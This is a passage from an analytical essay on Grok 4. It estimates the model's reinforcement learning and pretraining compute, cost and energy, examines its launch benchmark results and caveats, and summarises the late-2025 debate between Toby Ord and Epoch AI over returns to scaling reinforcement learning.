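Equal hours would therefore mean equal operations only if xAI generated text about as efficiently as it pretrained. The best argument that it did is the sixfold efficiency gain it announced. If updates reach 40% of peak, the 84% and 91% rollout shares that He and colleagues measured imply an overall utilisation of 9% and 5%. Six times the unrounded figures is 51% and 29%, roughly the normal range for pretraining. But this assumes that xAI started from a system as slow as the one He and colleagues studied and that the whole gain was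 in chip speed. xAI credited "algorithmic work" as well as infrastructure, and better algorithms usually reduce the number of operations a model needs. Eight months later, Denain and Wu still put the upper end of utilisation for reinforcement learning at 20%.

xAI's prices are sometimes a clue to the penalty too, since a chip processes input tokens in parallel, much as in pretraining, and generates output tokens one at a time. If prices follow chip time, the fivefold difference between input and output suggests that generation is five times less efficient. That isn't the penalty for reinforcement learning as a whole, though. Generation accounts for only a quarter of the arithmetic when the model learns from every token, so the overall penalty would be:

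(2 × 5 + 6) / 8 = 2

At that penalty, equal hours would give 1.5e26 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The penalty would approach 5 if xAI discarded most of the answers without training on them. Prices also include profit and depend on what competitors charge, so they are weaker evidence than measured time shares.

Colossus had enough chips for reinforcement learning to match pretraining in GPU-hours. Between 17 February, when about 200,000 chips were online, and Grok 4's release on 9 July, the cluster could supply at most 682 million GPU-hours. Reinforcement learning for 200 million GPU-hours would have taken 42 days on the whole cluster, or 83 days on half of it. Matching pretraining in operations, at 3e26 FLOP, would have taken 417 million GPU-hours at 20% utilisation or 833 million at 10%. This would have been possible only above about 12% utilisation, even if xAI had used every chip for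 Grok 4 throughout the period.

xAI didn't use every chip for Grok 4. According to Metacast, Musk said at the launch that version seven of the foundation model would finish training that month, so xAI was already pretraining Grok 4's successor. A colleague said the company had also recently trained a specialised coding model. Researchers needed chips for experiments as well. At 20% utilisation, using as many operations for reinforcement learning as for pretraining would have taken 61% of what the cluster could supply, which is possible but leaves little room for this other work.

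The reported tenfold increase over Grok 3 is also easier to explain if the comparison was in chip time rather than FLOP. If Grok 4's reinforcement learning matched 200 million chip-hours of pretraining, Grok 3's used about 20 million, or 25,000 chips for 33 days. That fits easily into the six weeks between the end of Grok 3's pretraining and its launch. If the comparison was in FLOP, Grok 3's reinforcement learning took 3e25 FLOP, which at 10% utilisation means 100,000 chips for 35 days. xAI could have done this too, especially since Grok 3's reasoning training continued after the launch, but it would have occupied half the new cluster or all of the old one.

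Equal operations would have required a very large set of training problems. If Grok 4 has 375 billion active parameters (an eighth of 3 trillion), generating a token and learning from it takes 3e12 FLOP. At that rate, 3e26 FLOP covers 100 trillion tokens, or 10 billion answers of 10,000 tokens each. With 16 answers per problem and the 50 to 100 passes through the data that He and colleagues call typical, xAI would have needed 6 to 12 million distinct problems. At 7.2e25 FLOP, the middle case for equal hours, it would have needed 1.5 to 3 million. He and colleagues used a little over 200,000 mathematics problems. Longer answers or a larger active share would reduce the number xAI needed, so this is only mild evidence against equal operations.

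xAI's way of talking about compute points in the same direction. Musk's comparisons for Grok 3 were probably counts of chips, and the announcement for Grok 4 mentions the number of GPUs just before the words "pretraining scale". Equal chip time is the likelier meaning. With 3e26 FLOP of pretraining, it puts Grok 4 at about 17 to 19 times GPT-4's training compute. With Epoch AI's higher estimate for Grok 3's pretraining, the same method gives 5.5e26 to 6.1e26, or 26 to 29 times.

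Even the lower figures for reinforcement learning would be a large change in how developers divide training compute. According to Epoch AI, most language models until recently used about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in all later training. For Grok 4, the ratio would be between 3 and 5.

### Epoch AI's 246 million hours

Epoch AI puts Grok 4's training compute at about 5e26 FLOP. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that the training took 246 million H100-hours, cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. It also estimates that the data centre and its gas-fired power supply consumed 750 million litres of water, and that generating the power from gas emitted the equivalent of 150,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

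Epoch's figures for cost, electricity, water and emissions all depend on the number of hours. Epoch multiplies the hours by an average power draw to get the electricity, and the electricity by standard rates to get the water and emissions. It calculates the cost once from the rental price of an H100, and again by spreading the purchase price of the hardware over its useful life and adding the electricity bill, which at Epoch's prices would be about $40 million. Both methods give $490 million. This agreement supports the price per hour but does not test whether 246 million is the right number of hours.

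Epoch's figure of 246 million chip-hours for Grok 4 rests on an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up training since Grok 3. It is only 23% more than the 200 million reported for Grok 3. If Epoch started from the Grok 3 figure, its estimate leaves 46 million chip-hours for everything xAI added, which is less than ten days on 200,000 chips. xAI's claim of equal chip time would require an additional 200 million.

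Epoch could have allowed for equal chip time within its total only if it assumed about 123 million hours for Grok 3. But performing the 4.6e26 FLOP that Epoch estimates in that time would take 104% of the H100's 16-bit peak, which is impossible, or 52% of its 8-bit peak, which is unusually high. A modest scale-up is the simpler explanation, and it also fits Epoch's FLOP figures. 5e26 is 9% more than 4.6e26, but because the larger figure is rounded, the difference could be anywhere from nothing to about 20%.

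Epoch's two totals imply an average utilisation of 57% of the 16-bit peak, which is also hard to reconcile with a large amount of reinforcement learning. If half the hours ran at 40% utilisation and half at 8% to 13%, the average would be 24% to 27%. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would narrow the gap but not close it. Most likely, Epoch's figure for the hours is too low.

Applying Epoch's cost and electricity per hour to the two readings of xAI's claim gives much larger totals:

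| Basis | H100-hours | FLOP | Cost | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate | 246 million | 5e26 | $490 million | 310 GWh |
| Equal chip time | 400 million | 3.6e26 to 4e26 | $800 million | 510 GWh |
| Equal operations, with reinforcement learning at 20% utilisation | 617 million | 6e26 | $1.2 billion | 790 GWh |

The second row has more hours but fewer operations than Epoch's estimate, so Epoch may have overestimated Grok 4's computation and underestimated its cost. If xAI reused Grok 3's base model, about $400 million of the $800 million was new spending, and the rest had already been spent on Grok 3. None of these figures includes experiments, failed runs or staff.

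### "100 times more training than Grok 2"

Musk gave a much bigger number when he opened the livestream. Buntz quotes him as saying that Grok 4 had "100 times more training than Grok 2". Musk said training had increased by an order of magnitude from Grok 2 to Grok 3, and by another from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

None of the estimates comes close. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 2 used 3.0e25 FLOP, so its total for Grok 4 is about 17 times as large. Assuming equal chip time gives a ratio of 12 to 13, and assuming equal operations gives 20.

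A hundred times Epoch's estimate of Grok 2's training compute would be 3e27 FLOP, more than Colossus could have produced by the release of Grok 4. If Colossus had run 100,000 chips without a break from 2 September 2024, then 200,000 from 17 February 2025 until the release, at the 40% utilisation of a good pretraining run, it would have completed 1.6e27 FLOP. In 8-bit arithmetic at 35% utilisation, it would have completed 2.7e27 FLOP, which is still too little and leaves no time for reinforcement learning, experiments or any other model. Musk's figure of a hundred times could be right only if Grok 2 used much less compute than Epoch estimates.

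Musk seems to have multiplied two increases that apply to different things. If Grok 2's training used 1 unit of compute, nearly all of it for pretraining, then Grok 3 used 10 units for pretraining and about 1 for reinforcement learning, assuming the slide measured chip time. Grok 4 kept the 10 units of pretraining and raised reinforcement learning from 1 unit to 10. Both increases were tenfold, but the total went from 1 to 11 to 20. Right after Musk's claim, a colleague on stage, apparently the research scientist Tony Wu, said that there were "two types of training compute" and that xAI had scaled up pretraining for Grok 3 and reasoning for Grok 4.

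## July and August 2025: How Grok 4 performed and why

xAI credited a set of record scores to Grok 4's extra reinforcement learning. Some of the scores came from Grok 4 and others from Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several copies of the model at once, and only some of the tests allowed tools. The day after the launch, Willison couldn't tell which of the two models had produced the results. The conditions matter because, without tools or parallel copies, Grok 4 was only slightly ahead of its best rivals on most tests.

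### The launch results

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, some of which include images. Nearly 1,000 specialists in more than 100 disciplines wrote them, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*. The scores in the table are percentages, except those for Vending-Bench, which measures how much money a model makes running a simulated vending-machine business.

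| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4 Heavy | Best rival xAI showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE, all questions, no tools | 25.4 | – | – |
| HLE, all questions, with tools | 38.6 | 44.4 | 26.9 |
| HLE, text-only questions, with tools | – | 50.7 | – |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 15.9 | – | 8.6 |
| GPQA | 87.5 | 88.9 | 86.4 |
| USAMO 2025 | – | 61.9 | 49.4 |
| Vending-Bench | $4,694 | – | $2,077 |

Accounts of the launch disagree about which Grok 4 setup scored 44.4%. TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier, posting record benchmark scores* (2025) simply calls it Grok 4's score, while Beebom's *Elon Musk’s Grok 4 AI Models Set New Benchmark Records* credits it to Grok 4 Heavy with tools. Beebom is right, because the caption on xAI's chart reads "Full set (April 3, 2025) with Python and Internet tools".

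Heavy also used tools to score 50.7%, but that score excludes questions with images. If a seventh of the questions include an image, the two scores imply that Heavy answered only about 7% of those correctly. The claim that Grok 4 was the "first model to score 50%" therefore depended on excluding the image questions, where it did worst.

Each ARC-AGI-2 task is a visual puzzle that shows a few grids before and after a transformation, and the model has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rival that scored 8.6% was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which also came second on Vending-Bench. xAI averaged the Vending-Bench results over five runs and reported a human result of $844.

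The USAMO is a United States mathematical olympiad for high-school students, with six problems that require full proofs. xAI graded Grok 4 Heavy's proofs itself. It later told Epoch AI that Heavy had reliably solved the two easiest problems and one of medium difficulty, and had sometimes earned most of the credit on the two hardest.

### Training, tools and parallel attempts

xAI published scores with and without tools for HLE and for two mathematics competitions. HLE is the better test for splitting the gain into steps, because Grok 4 already scored at least 90% on both competitions without tools, which left little room for anything else to help. The missing piece is a starting point without tools, which xAI's *Grok 4 Fast* (2025) supplies for Grok 3 mini, the smaller model from February.

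| Model and condition | HLE score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini, no tools | 11.0 | – |
| Grok 4, no tools | 25.4 | 14.4 |
| Grok 4, with tools | 38.6 | 13.2 |
| Grok 4 Heavy, with tools | 44.4 | 5.8 |

Training accounts for about 43% of the total gain, tools for 40% and parallel attempts for 17%. The training share includes the effect of any difference in size between the two models, and HLE tests obscure knowledge, which a larger model tends to have more of. So reinforcement learning could have contributed well under 14 points to that first step.

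Reinforcement learning also contributed to the gain from tools. xAI trained Grok 4 to decide when to run code and what to search for, and a model without that training would probably have gained less from the same tools. The two effects can't be separated because xAI did not publish the tool score of a version trained without tools. Some of the 13 points may also come from web pages that discuss the exam's questions. xAI did not mention blocking such pages in its announcement, and Epoch AI's reviewer found that Heavy's web searches often turned up write-ups of the problems he was trying to test it on.

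The effect of parallel attempts is easier to isolate because they come after training, although xAI may have trained Heavy to compare answers. Musk said at the launch that the copies work independently and then share their findings. He said this was better than a majority vote, since often only one copy "figures out the trick". xAI's announcement illustrates the process with three copies. If that is the usual number, Heavy used at least three times as much compute per question and scored 5.8 points higher on HLE and 1.4 points higher on GPQA, or about three of GPQA's 198 questions.

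OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a month after Grok 4. In a later xAI table, GPT-5 scores 24.8% on HLE without tools, less than a percentage point below Grok 4.

### What outsiders measured

ARC Prize, the organisation that runs ARC-AGI-2, confirmed the 15.9% score. The test has 120 tasks at this level, so Grok 4 solved about 19 and Claude Opus 4 about 10. ARC Prize regarded scores below 10% as noisy and thought Grok 4 was the first model to score clearly above that noise. A difference of nine tasks is still weak evidence for "nearly double", but Grok 4 kept its lead after GPT-5 was released. According to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*, GPT-5 scored 9.9% at $0.73 per task, against roughly 16% for Grok 4 at $2 to $4. On the easier ARC-AGI-1, Grok 4 led by only about two points and cost twice as much.

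*Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, an article in The Batch, reports that Artificial Analysis ranked Grok 4 above Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-pro on GPQA, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2024. Artificial Analysis measured Grok 4's score on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) at 24%, close to the 25.4% that xAI reported without tools, so xAI's main no-tool results were sound.

xAI paid Epoch AI to examine the model's mathematics in more depth, and Epoch kept editorial control. In Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*, Grok 4 averaged 88% on three sets of short-answer competition problems, against 85% for the previous best models. Epoch's reviewer attributed the improvement to longer and more reliable calculation. One problem asks for the probability that a line through two random points in a regular hexagon crosses a pair of opposite sides. The official solution builds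 up to the hexagon from triangles and rectangles. Grok 4 was the first model to solve it in tests by MathArena, an independent evaluation project, but did so by writing the whole problem as a quadruple integral.

Grok 4 did much worse on proofs. On the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), MathArena had it write 32 solutions to each problem and pick the best one for human graders. It scored 12%, and most of the solutions it wrote gave a final answer with no argument. xAI suggested a short prompt that it had used in training, which raised the score to 21%, but Grok 4 still got no more than 3 out of 7 points for any solution.

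One would expect this from a model trained mostly on problems with automatically checkable answers. The reward depends on the final answer, so training encourages correct answers but does little to encourage written proofs. Epoch also reviewed Heavy's attempts at the two hardest USAMO problems and thought xAI's graders might have been generous. One attempt relied on known results about a particular kind of graph and contained a step that is valid only for finitely many points, although the problem has infinitely many. The other was supposed to show how to share out whole cupcakes but showed only how to share out fractions of them.

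Epoch also ran Grok 4 on its FrontierMath test, whose problems are private. Grok 4 scored 12% and 14% in two runs, behind OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini at 19% but ahead of every other model Epoch had run. It solved six problems that no model had solved in Epoch's earlier runs. It solved one of the 48 problems in the hardest tier.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured performance on longer software tasks. It times human experts on each task, then fits a curve to find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). This length, called the 50% horizon, was 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4 and 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3. METR published Grok 4's result on 20 July, and GPT-5 beat it 17 days later with 2 hours 17 minutes.

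The ranking reverses if the model has to succeed 80% of the time. Grok 4's horizon then falls to 15 minutes, compared with 20 for both o3 and Claude Opus 4. Although Grok 4 could do harder tasks than o3, it was less dependable on easy ones. It failed some tasks that take a person only seconds or minutes, which flattens its fitted curve.

Programming was a relative weakness in other tests too. Grok 4 came behind o4-mini on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, and fourth on HumanEval, a set of short coding exercises. *Grok 4 Various Things* (Mowshowitz, 2025), a roundup of early tests and reactions, reports that it also came fourth on Aider's polyglot test, behind two versions of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Musk complained that Cursor, a popular coding program, was garbling its communication with Grok. Mowshowitz found this possible but suspicious, since Cursor presumably treated rival models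 similarly.

Grok 4's worst result came from Yupp, a site where ordinary users compare answers to their own questions. It ranked 66th after about 6,000 uses, below Grok 3. Yupp blamed its slowness, but that can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.5 was also very slow and had the site's highest score. GPT-4.5 had no long reasoning stage, so reinforcement learning on checkable problems may have done little for the qualities these users wanted. However, many of them were probably asking for writing or conversation, where even Grok 4's admirers found it weak.

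### Public questions and selected comparisons

TBPN Digest took Grok 4 Heavy's perfect score on AIME 2025 as a sign of contamination, meaning that the model had seen the questions in training. This was possible because the exam had been public for five months. MathArena's agreement with xAI's scores isn't evidence against contamination, because MathArena used the same public questions.

One of the exam's problems gives better evidence on whether Grok 4 had memorised the answers. The task is to count the ordered triples of positive integers up to 3^6 whose cubes add up to a multiple of 3^7. Epoch AI's reviewer gave it to Grok 4 without tools 100 times, and the model got it right twice. If it had memorised the answer, it should have done far better. But a short Python program solves the problem easily, and xAI got its higher AIME scores by letting the model use Python. Epoch called that setting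 inappropriate for a competition that people take by hand. The perfect score probably came more from using Python than from leaked answers, and Grok 4's score of 91.7% without tools is the fairer figure.

Contamination is harder to rule out on ARC-AGI-2. The 15.9% comes from 120 "semi-private" tasks, which ARC Prize doesn't publish but has sent to companies' commercial systems to test models. The organisation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), says this creates some risk of leakage. ARC Prize keeps another 120 tasks fully private. To Mowshowitz, the result seemed too good for a model of Grok 4's general quality, so he suspected that xAI had trained it on puzzles of the same kind, though not on the test itself.

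He made the same argument about the benchmarks as a whole. He thought xAI had aimed its reinforcement learning at exam-style problems, which he didn't exactly consider cheating, and that the model disappointed on anything messier. The economist Alex Tabarrok and Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, reached similar conclusions after trying it. The low Yupp ranking and the bare answers on the olympiad fit this explanation. But Grok 4 was also near the top on FrontierMath, whose problems are private, and on METR's tasks, which involve long practical work. Narrow training may explain why the model was uneven, but these results suggest that its strengths were real.

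xAI's choice of comparisons also flattered the model. The video review *Grok 4 - 10 New Things to Know* pointed out that the vertical axes on its charts did not start at zero, which exaggerated the leads. Google's unreleased Gemini Deep Think appeared in the USAMO chart, where Heavy beat it, but not in the LiveCodeBench chart, where it would have beaten Heavy. Epoch's complaint about self-graded proofs applies more widely, since it knew of no company that met its standard of blind outside grading against a published rubric.

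### Accuracy against training compute

xAI's announcement has a chart titled "Performance over training", the nearest thing it published to a measurement of returns to reinforcement learning. The vertical axis gives accuracy on the text-only HLE questions, counting one final answer per question. The horizontal axis is labelled "Compute". The curve passes through three stages, called "No tool", "With tool" and "TTC", which stands for test-time compute.

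The chart's horizontal axis has no units, so readers can't calculate how many points each doubling of compute added. If the axis is linear, a straight line would mean that every additional GPU-hour brought the same benefit, but if it is logarithmic, each equal gain would have taken several times as much compute as the last. The chart also doesn't show whether the axis starts from zero or from the end of pretraining.

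The stages make the chart even harder to interpret. Accuracy can jump when the model gets a search engine, even without more training, and the last stage uses compute for answering rather than training. By xAI's own scores, some of the gains came from tools and parallel attempts, so the curve doesn't show the effect of training alone.

xAI described the training run as showing "smooth performance gains", which is useful to know. At this scale, reinforcement learning could have become unstable or stopped improving the model early, and apparently it did neither. But a smooth curve along one run is a learning curve, not a scaling law. A scaling law compares separate runs that each finished with a different budget and with settings chosen for that budget. Partway through a long run, the model has used a tenth of the compute, but it isn't the model that a developer would get by planning for a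 tenth from the start.

Grok 4's answers may also have grown longer during the run, as they did in the training that He and colleagues studied. If so, later versions of the model used more compute on every question, and the curve combines the effects of more training and more thinking. To separate them, xAI would have had to test each saved version with the same limit on answer length. Even a well-labelled curve would not show where the gains level off, because xAI stopped at one budget.

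### Grok 3 (Think) and Grok 4

Comparing Grok 4 with Grok 3 (Think), the reasoning version from February, is the closest public test of more reinforcement learning on similar pretraining. xAI seems to have used about the same pretraining compute for both and ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for Grok 4. However, few benchmarks have published scores for both models.

| Test | Grok 3 (Think) | Grok 4 | Problem with the comparison |
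|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, one attempt | 77.3 | 91.7 | Questions were public for longer before Grok 4 |
| GPQA | 84.6 | 87.5 | Grok 3's score may come from voting |
| LiveCodeBench | 79.4 | 79.0 | Different sets of questions |

The AIME result is the best of the three. Data Phoenix gives Grok 3's score from single attempts, and Grok 4's is also from single attempts, without tools. Grok 4 scored 14 points higher, which is about four of the exam's 30 questions, and made nearly two-thirds fewer errors. Grok 3 had scored 93.3% with a majority vote over 64 attempts, and Grok 4 came within two points of that with one attempt. So on this exam, the extra training mostly made the model reliable at problems Grok 3 could already solve some of the time.

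The GPQA gain is only 2.9 points, or about six questions. xAI gave Grok 3's 84.6% straight after the voted AIME score and did not say whether it was also a voted score. If it was, the true gain is larger. Grok 4 still had room to improve, since later models have reached 97%, according to Epoch AI. The LiveCodeBench scores can't be compared because Grok 3 answered problems from October 2024 to February 2025 and Grok 4 answered problems from January to May 2025.

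Outside evaluators could not supply the missing scores because xAI never offered Grok 3 (Think) to developers. Artificial Analysis lists the model without scores. The best substitute is Grok 3 mini, which xAI later tested under the same conditions as Grok 4. xAI's September table gives single-attempt scores and includes Grok 4 Fast, a much cheaper model released that month. HMMT is a mathematics tournament somewhat harder than AIME.

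| Test | Grok 3 mini | Grok 4 | Grok 4 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 79.0 | 87.5 | 85.7 |
| AIME 2025, no tools | 83.0 | 91.7 | 92.0 |
| HMMT 2025, no tools | 74.0 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| HLE, no tools | 11.0 | 25.4 | 20.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, January to May | 70.0 | 79.0 | 80.0 |

Grok 4 gained between 8 and 16 points on every test, but it was also a larger model. Grok 4 Fast's results suggest that size mattered little for mathematics and coding. It matched or beat Grok 4 on all three tests in those subjects while using 40% fewer thinking tokens, and fell clearly behind only on HLE, where knowledge counts for more. Grok 4's compute was not necessarily wasted, because xAI built Grok 4 Fast on what it had learned from the larger model and may have trained it on that model's answers.

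The largest change was on ARC-AGI. Grok 4 scored about 16% on ARC-AGI-2 and about 68% on ARC-AGI-1, while Epoch AI lists Grok 3 mini at 0% and 17%. Mowshowitz thought the ARC-AGI results were the most likely to reflect targeted training.

Grok 4 stands out less on the Epoch AI Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Grok 3 mini scores 141 and Grok 4 scores 147, with 90% intervals that overlap slightly. OpenAI's o3-mini and o3 have almost exactly the same scores, respectively, and o3 came out three months before Grok 4. GPT-5 scores 150, although Epoch estimates that its training used about an eighth as much compute as Grok 4's. Epoch labels both compute figures "speculative".

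None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. Grok 4's wider range of training problems could have raised its scores on GPQA and HLE even without additional compute. If the sixfold efficiency gain that xAI claimed meant that the model learned as much from a sixth of the operations, Grok 4's reinforcement learning was equivalent to 60 times Grok 3's, and each tenfold increase produced a correspondingly smaller gain. Training with tools may have changed how the model reasons even without them. Grok 4 also wrote relatively long answers, so some of its improvement may come from using more computation while answering.

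Grok 4's base model is also uncertain. If "version six" was an improved base model rather than Grok 3's, better pretraining data or methods could explain part of the gain. Most of these differences favoured Grok 4, so crediting the whole improvement to additional reinforcement learning compute probably overstates its effect.

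## Late 2025: The argument over returns to reinforcement learning

Grok 4 did not settle whether developers should keep multiplying reinforcement learning compute. xAI's chart of accuracy against compute had no units, so the debate in late 2025 relied mostly on evidence from OpenAI's models. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, calculated that reinforcement learning needs vastly larger increases in compute than pretraining does for the same improvement. Epoch AI had estimated far higher returns a month earlier. But both expected costs to rise steeply once reinforcement learning used as much compute as pretraining, which xAI said had happened with Grok 4.

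### Ord's slopes

When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published two graphs of accuracy on the AIME mathematics exam. In one, accuracy rises as OpenAI adds reinforcement learning compute. In the other, it rises as the finished model spends more test-time compute on each question. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic, and OpenAI left the numbers off them. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), judged that each axis covers a factor of about 100. He later found a labelled copy that confirms this and reproduced it in a preprint, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*

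He read these changes off the graphs, and added a longer training curve from OpenAI's launch video for o3, the successor to o1:

| What OpenAI increased | Increase | AIME accuracy | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time compute, o1 | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 30 |
| Reinforcement learning, o1 | 100 times | 33% to 66% | 16.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, o1 then o3 | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | 15.5 |

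The slope for reinforcement learning is about half the slope for test-time compute, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases. That squares the multiple:

reinforcement learning multiple = (test-time multiple)²

Going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times more test-time compute or, by this rule, 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Ord rounded up to get the 10,000 figure. A 60-point gain would take about 4,300 times more compute at 16.5 points per tenfold increase, and about 7,400 times more at 15.5 points.

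The rule also implies that ten times more reinforcement learning improves results about as much as three times more test-time compute. Ord checked this against OpenAI's graphs of accuracy by answer length. OpenAI had trained o3 with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score. He found the same threefold reduction in tokens between o3 and GPT-5, but this doesn't confirm the rule again, because he had no figure for GPT-5's reinforcement learning and inferred another tenfold increase from the pattern.

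To compare reinforcement learning with pretraining, Ord also needed to know how much test-time compute matches a given increase in pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times more pretraining compute. Two earlier estimates, one from Andy Jones's 2021 research on board games and one from Epoch AI in 2023, suggest that 100 times more training is equivalent to about 1,000 times more test-time compute. Squaring 1,000 gives a million, so an improvement the size of a GPT generation would take a million times more reinforcement learning. At that rate, a tenfold increase in pretraining is equivalent to a thousandfold increase in reinforcement learning.

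This last conversion is the weakest part of the calculation. Both estimates predate reasoning models, and Ord calls the result an educated guess. The conversion also combines a slope from a mathematics exam with a general claim about GPT generations, which improved partly by gaining a great deal of factual knowledge that longer thinking can't supply.

Ord thought the poor returns made sense because reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. In a comment on *How well does RL scale?*, the copy of the essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, a reader objected that being less efficient by a constant factor shifts the whole curve sideways without flattening it. Longer answers could flatten it. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the steps, so 100 times more compute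 allows only ten times more steps. Accuracy that rises with the logarithm of the steps would then rise half as fast against compute. Answers got about ten times longer in the training run that He and colleagues studied, so this may explain part of the threefold difference from pretraining.

### Epoch AI's account of GPT-5

Epoch AI wrote in September 2025 that, with the methods developers discovered around September 2024, tripling the compute for post-training (everything after pretraining) was at least as useful as tripling the compute for pretraining. It also required far less additional compute. If a developer uses 100 units of compute for pretraining and 1 for post-training, tripling post-training adds 2% to the total, while tripling pretraining adds 198%.

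This is the basis of the tenfold saving in pretraining that Epoch used to explain how GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 with less training compute. According to Epoch, OpenAI didn't apply the same post-training to GPT-4.5, or keep training the smaller model until it had used as much compute as GPT-4.5, because it didn't have enough time, problems to train on, or spare chips for experiments. Each experiment takes longer on a larger model. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting GPT-5 since 2023. So OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could by August 2025. It probably saved nothing on development as a whole, since Epoch estimates that its spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

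GPT-5 doesn't show which exchange rate is right. If OpenAI had raised reinforcement learning compute a hundredfold, from 1% of pretraining compute to 100%, the run's total compute would only have doubled. Even at Ord's rate, that would have helped as much as multiplying pretraining compute by 4.6. Ord himself said that developers had got their early gains "for free", and the two sides disagree about the gains after that.

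### The cost of another tenfold increase

Let r be the cost of reinforcement learning as a fraction of the cost of pretraining. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning then multiplies the whole training budget by:

(1 + 10r) / (1 + r)

| Reinforcement learning before the increase, as a share of pretraining | Budget multiple |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 |
| 10% | 1.8 |
| 100% | 5.5 |
| 1,000% | 9.2 |

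Epoch cited an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, a developer whose post-training compute started at 1% of its pretraining compute would reach parity in eight months and ten times pretraining in a year. Epoch concluded that this growth probably couldn't last "much more than a year". Ord reached the same conclusion and used xAI's launch slide for Grok 4 as his example of a model at parity.

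If Grok 4's pretraining and reinforcement learning used equal chip time, each took about 200 million H100-hours, and together they cost about $800 million. Ten times as much reinforcement learning would raise the total to 2.2 billion hours and $4.4 billion. The reinforcement learning alone would occupy 200,000 H100s for 417 days. xAI would also need ten times as many training problems, 15 to 30 million by the earlier estimate, unless it reused each one more often.

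The factor of 5.5 applies to chip time and money. Total FLOP would rise by a factor of only 2.5 to 3.3, because reinforcement learning made up a smaller share of Grok 4's arithmetic than of its chip time. Reusing a base model, as xAI may have done, would not avoid the increase in cost, because reinforcement learning would then be the entire new cost and would rise by the full factor of ten.

Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, the exchange rate between them starts to matter. If Epoch's rate still held, tripling reinforcement learning would improve the model at least as much as tripling pretraining, and either would double the compute budget. At Ord's rate, ten times as much reinforcement learning would bring the same gain as 2.2 times as much pretraining. The first would multiply the budget by 5.5 and the second by only 1.6.

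Grok 4's even split of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning was reasonable whether the two stages bring equal gains or reinforcement learning brings a third as much, as Ord estimates. If each stage adds a fixed amount of capability every time its compute multiplies by ten, the best share for reinforcement learning is its gain divided by the sum of both gains. That share is half the budget if the gains are equal and a quarter under Ord's estimate. But a developer who spends half when a quarter would be best wastes only about 12% of the money. The larger disagreement is over how much any further spending would improve the model.

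Ord estimated that developers had already increased reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training. He wrote that another millionfold increase would cost a million times as much. The formula gives a figure closer to 500,000 times, which is still impossible. In October he expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5, from ten times more reinforcement learning. In the preprint he wrote in November, he expected "another jump or two" from ten or a hundred times more.

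### Ceilings and the price of long answers

Ord's slopes come from a range in which both kinds of scaling still work. One LessWrong commenter argued that this misses the main reason for reinforcement learning, which is to raise the level at which extra thinking stops helping. He asked Ord whether a hypothetical earlier version of Grok 4, with 10,000 times less reinforcement learning, could match the finished model by thinking 100 times longer. Ord's rule implies that it could, if the rule applies that far back.

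Ord replied that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from enabling longer thinking. In the comparison he relied on, a reasoning model used about 30 times more tokens than its likely base model, and the extra length accounted for most of the gain. The developer therefore pays for the training and then for every long answer. The commenter accepted this, but expected the next thousandfold increase in reinforcement learning to bring at least as much benefit as the last one, by enabling still longer answers.

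Users have to find that benefit worth its price. Ord noted that many consumers pay about $1 a day, and that 1,000 times more computation per question would raise this to $1,000 a day. He thought most people might eventually pay $10 a day. The commenter expected people to pay much more for a model that could complete much longer tasks. This seems plausible for companies that would otherwise hire someone, as Ord partly conceded, but less plausible for ordinary subscribers.

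Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied directly to Ord and argued that the price of long answers doesn't stay high. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. Because the newer model cost more per token, the total cost fell about threefold in those eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch estimated that such costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year, but warned that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, since small models trained on a larger model's answers do better on benchmarks than on other work.

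Epoch also doubted the slopes because Ord had read them from a few points on graphs with hidden axes. The labelled copy in Ord's preprint resolves part of this objection, but not the part about the number of points. Epoch's stronger argument is that OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a tiny part of the budget, and that better methods could have made the slope steeper since.

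The graph in OpenAI's o3 video also shares a weakness with xAI's chart for Grok 4. It shows accuracy during training, so it is a learning curve, which understates what a developer could get from more compute if the best settings change with the compute budget.

### Controlled experiments

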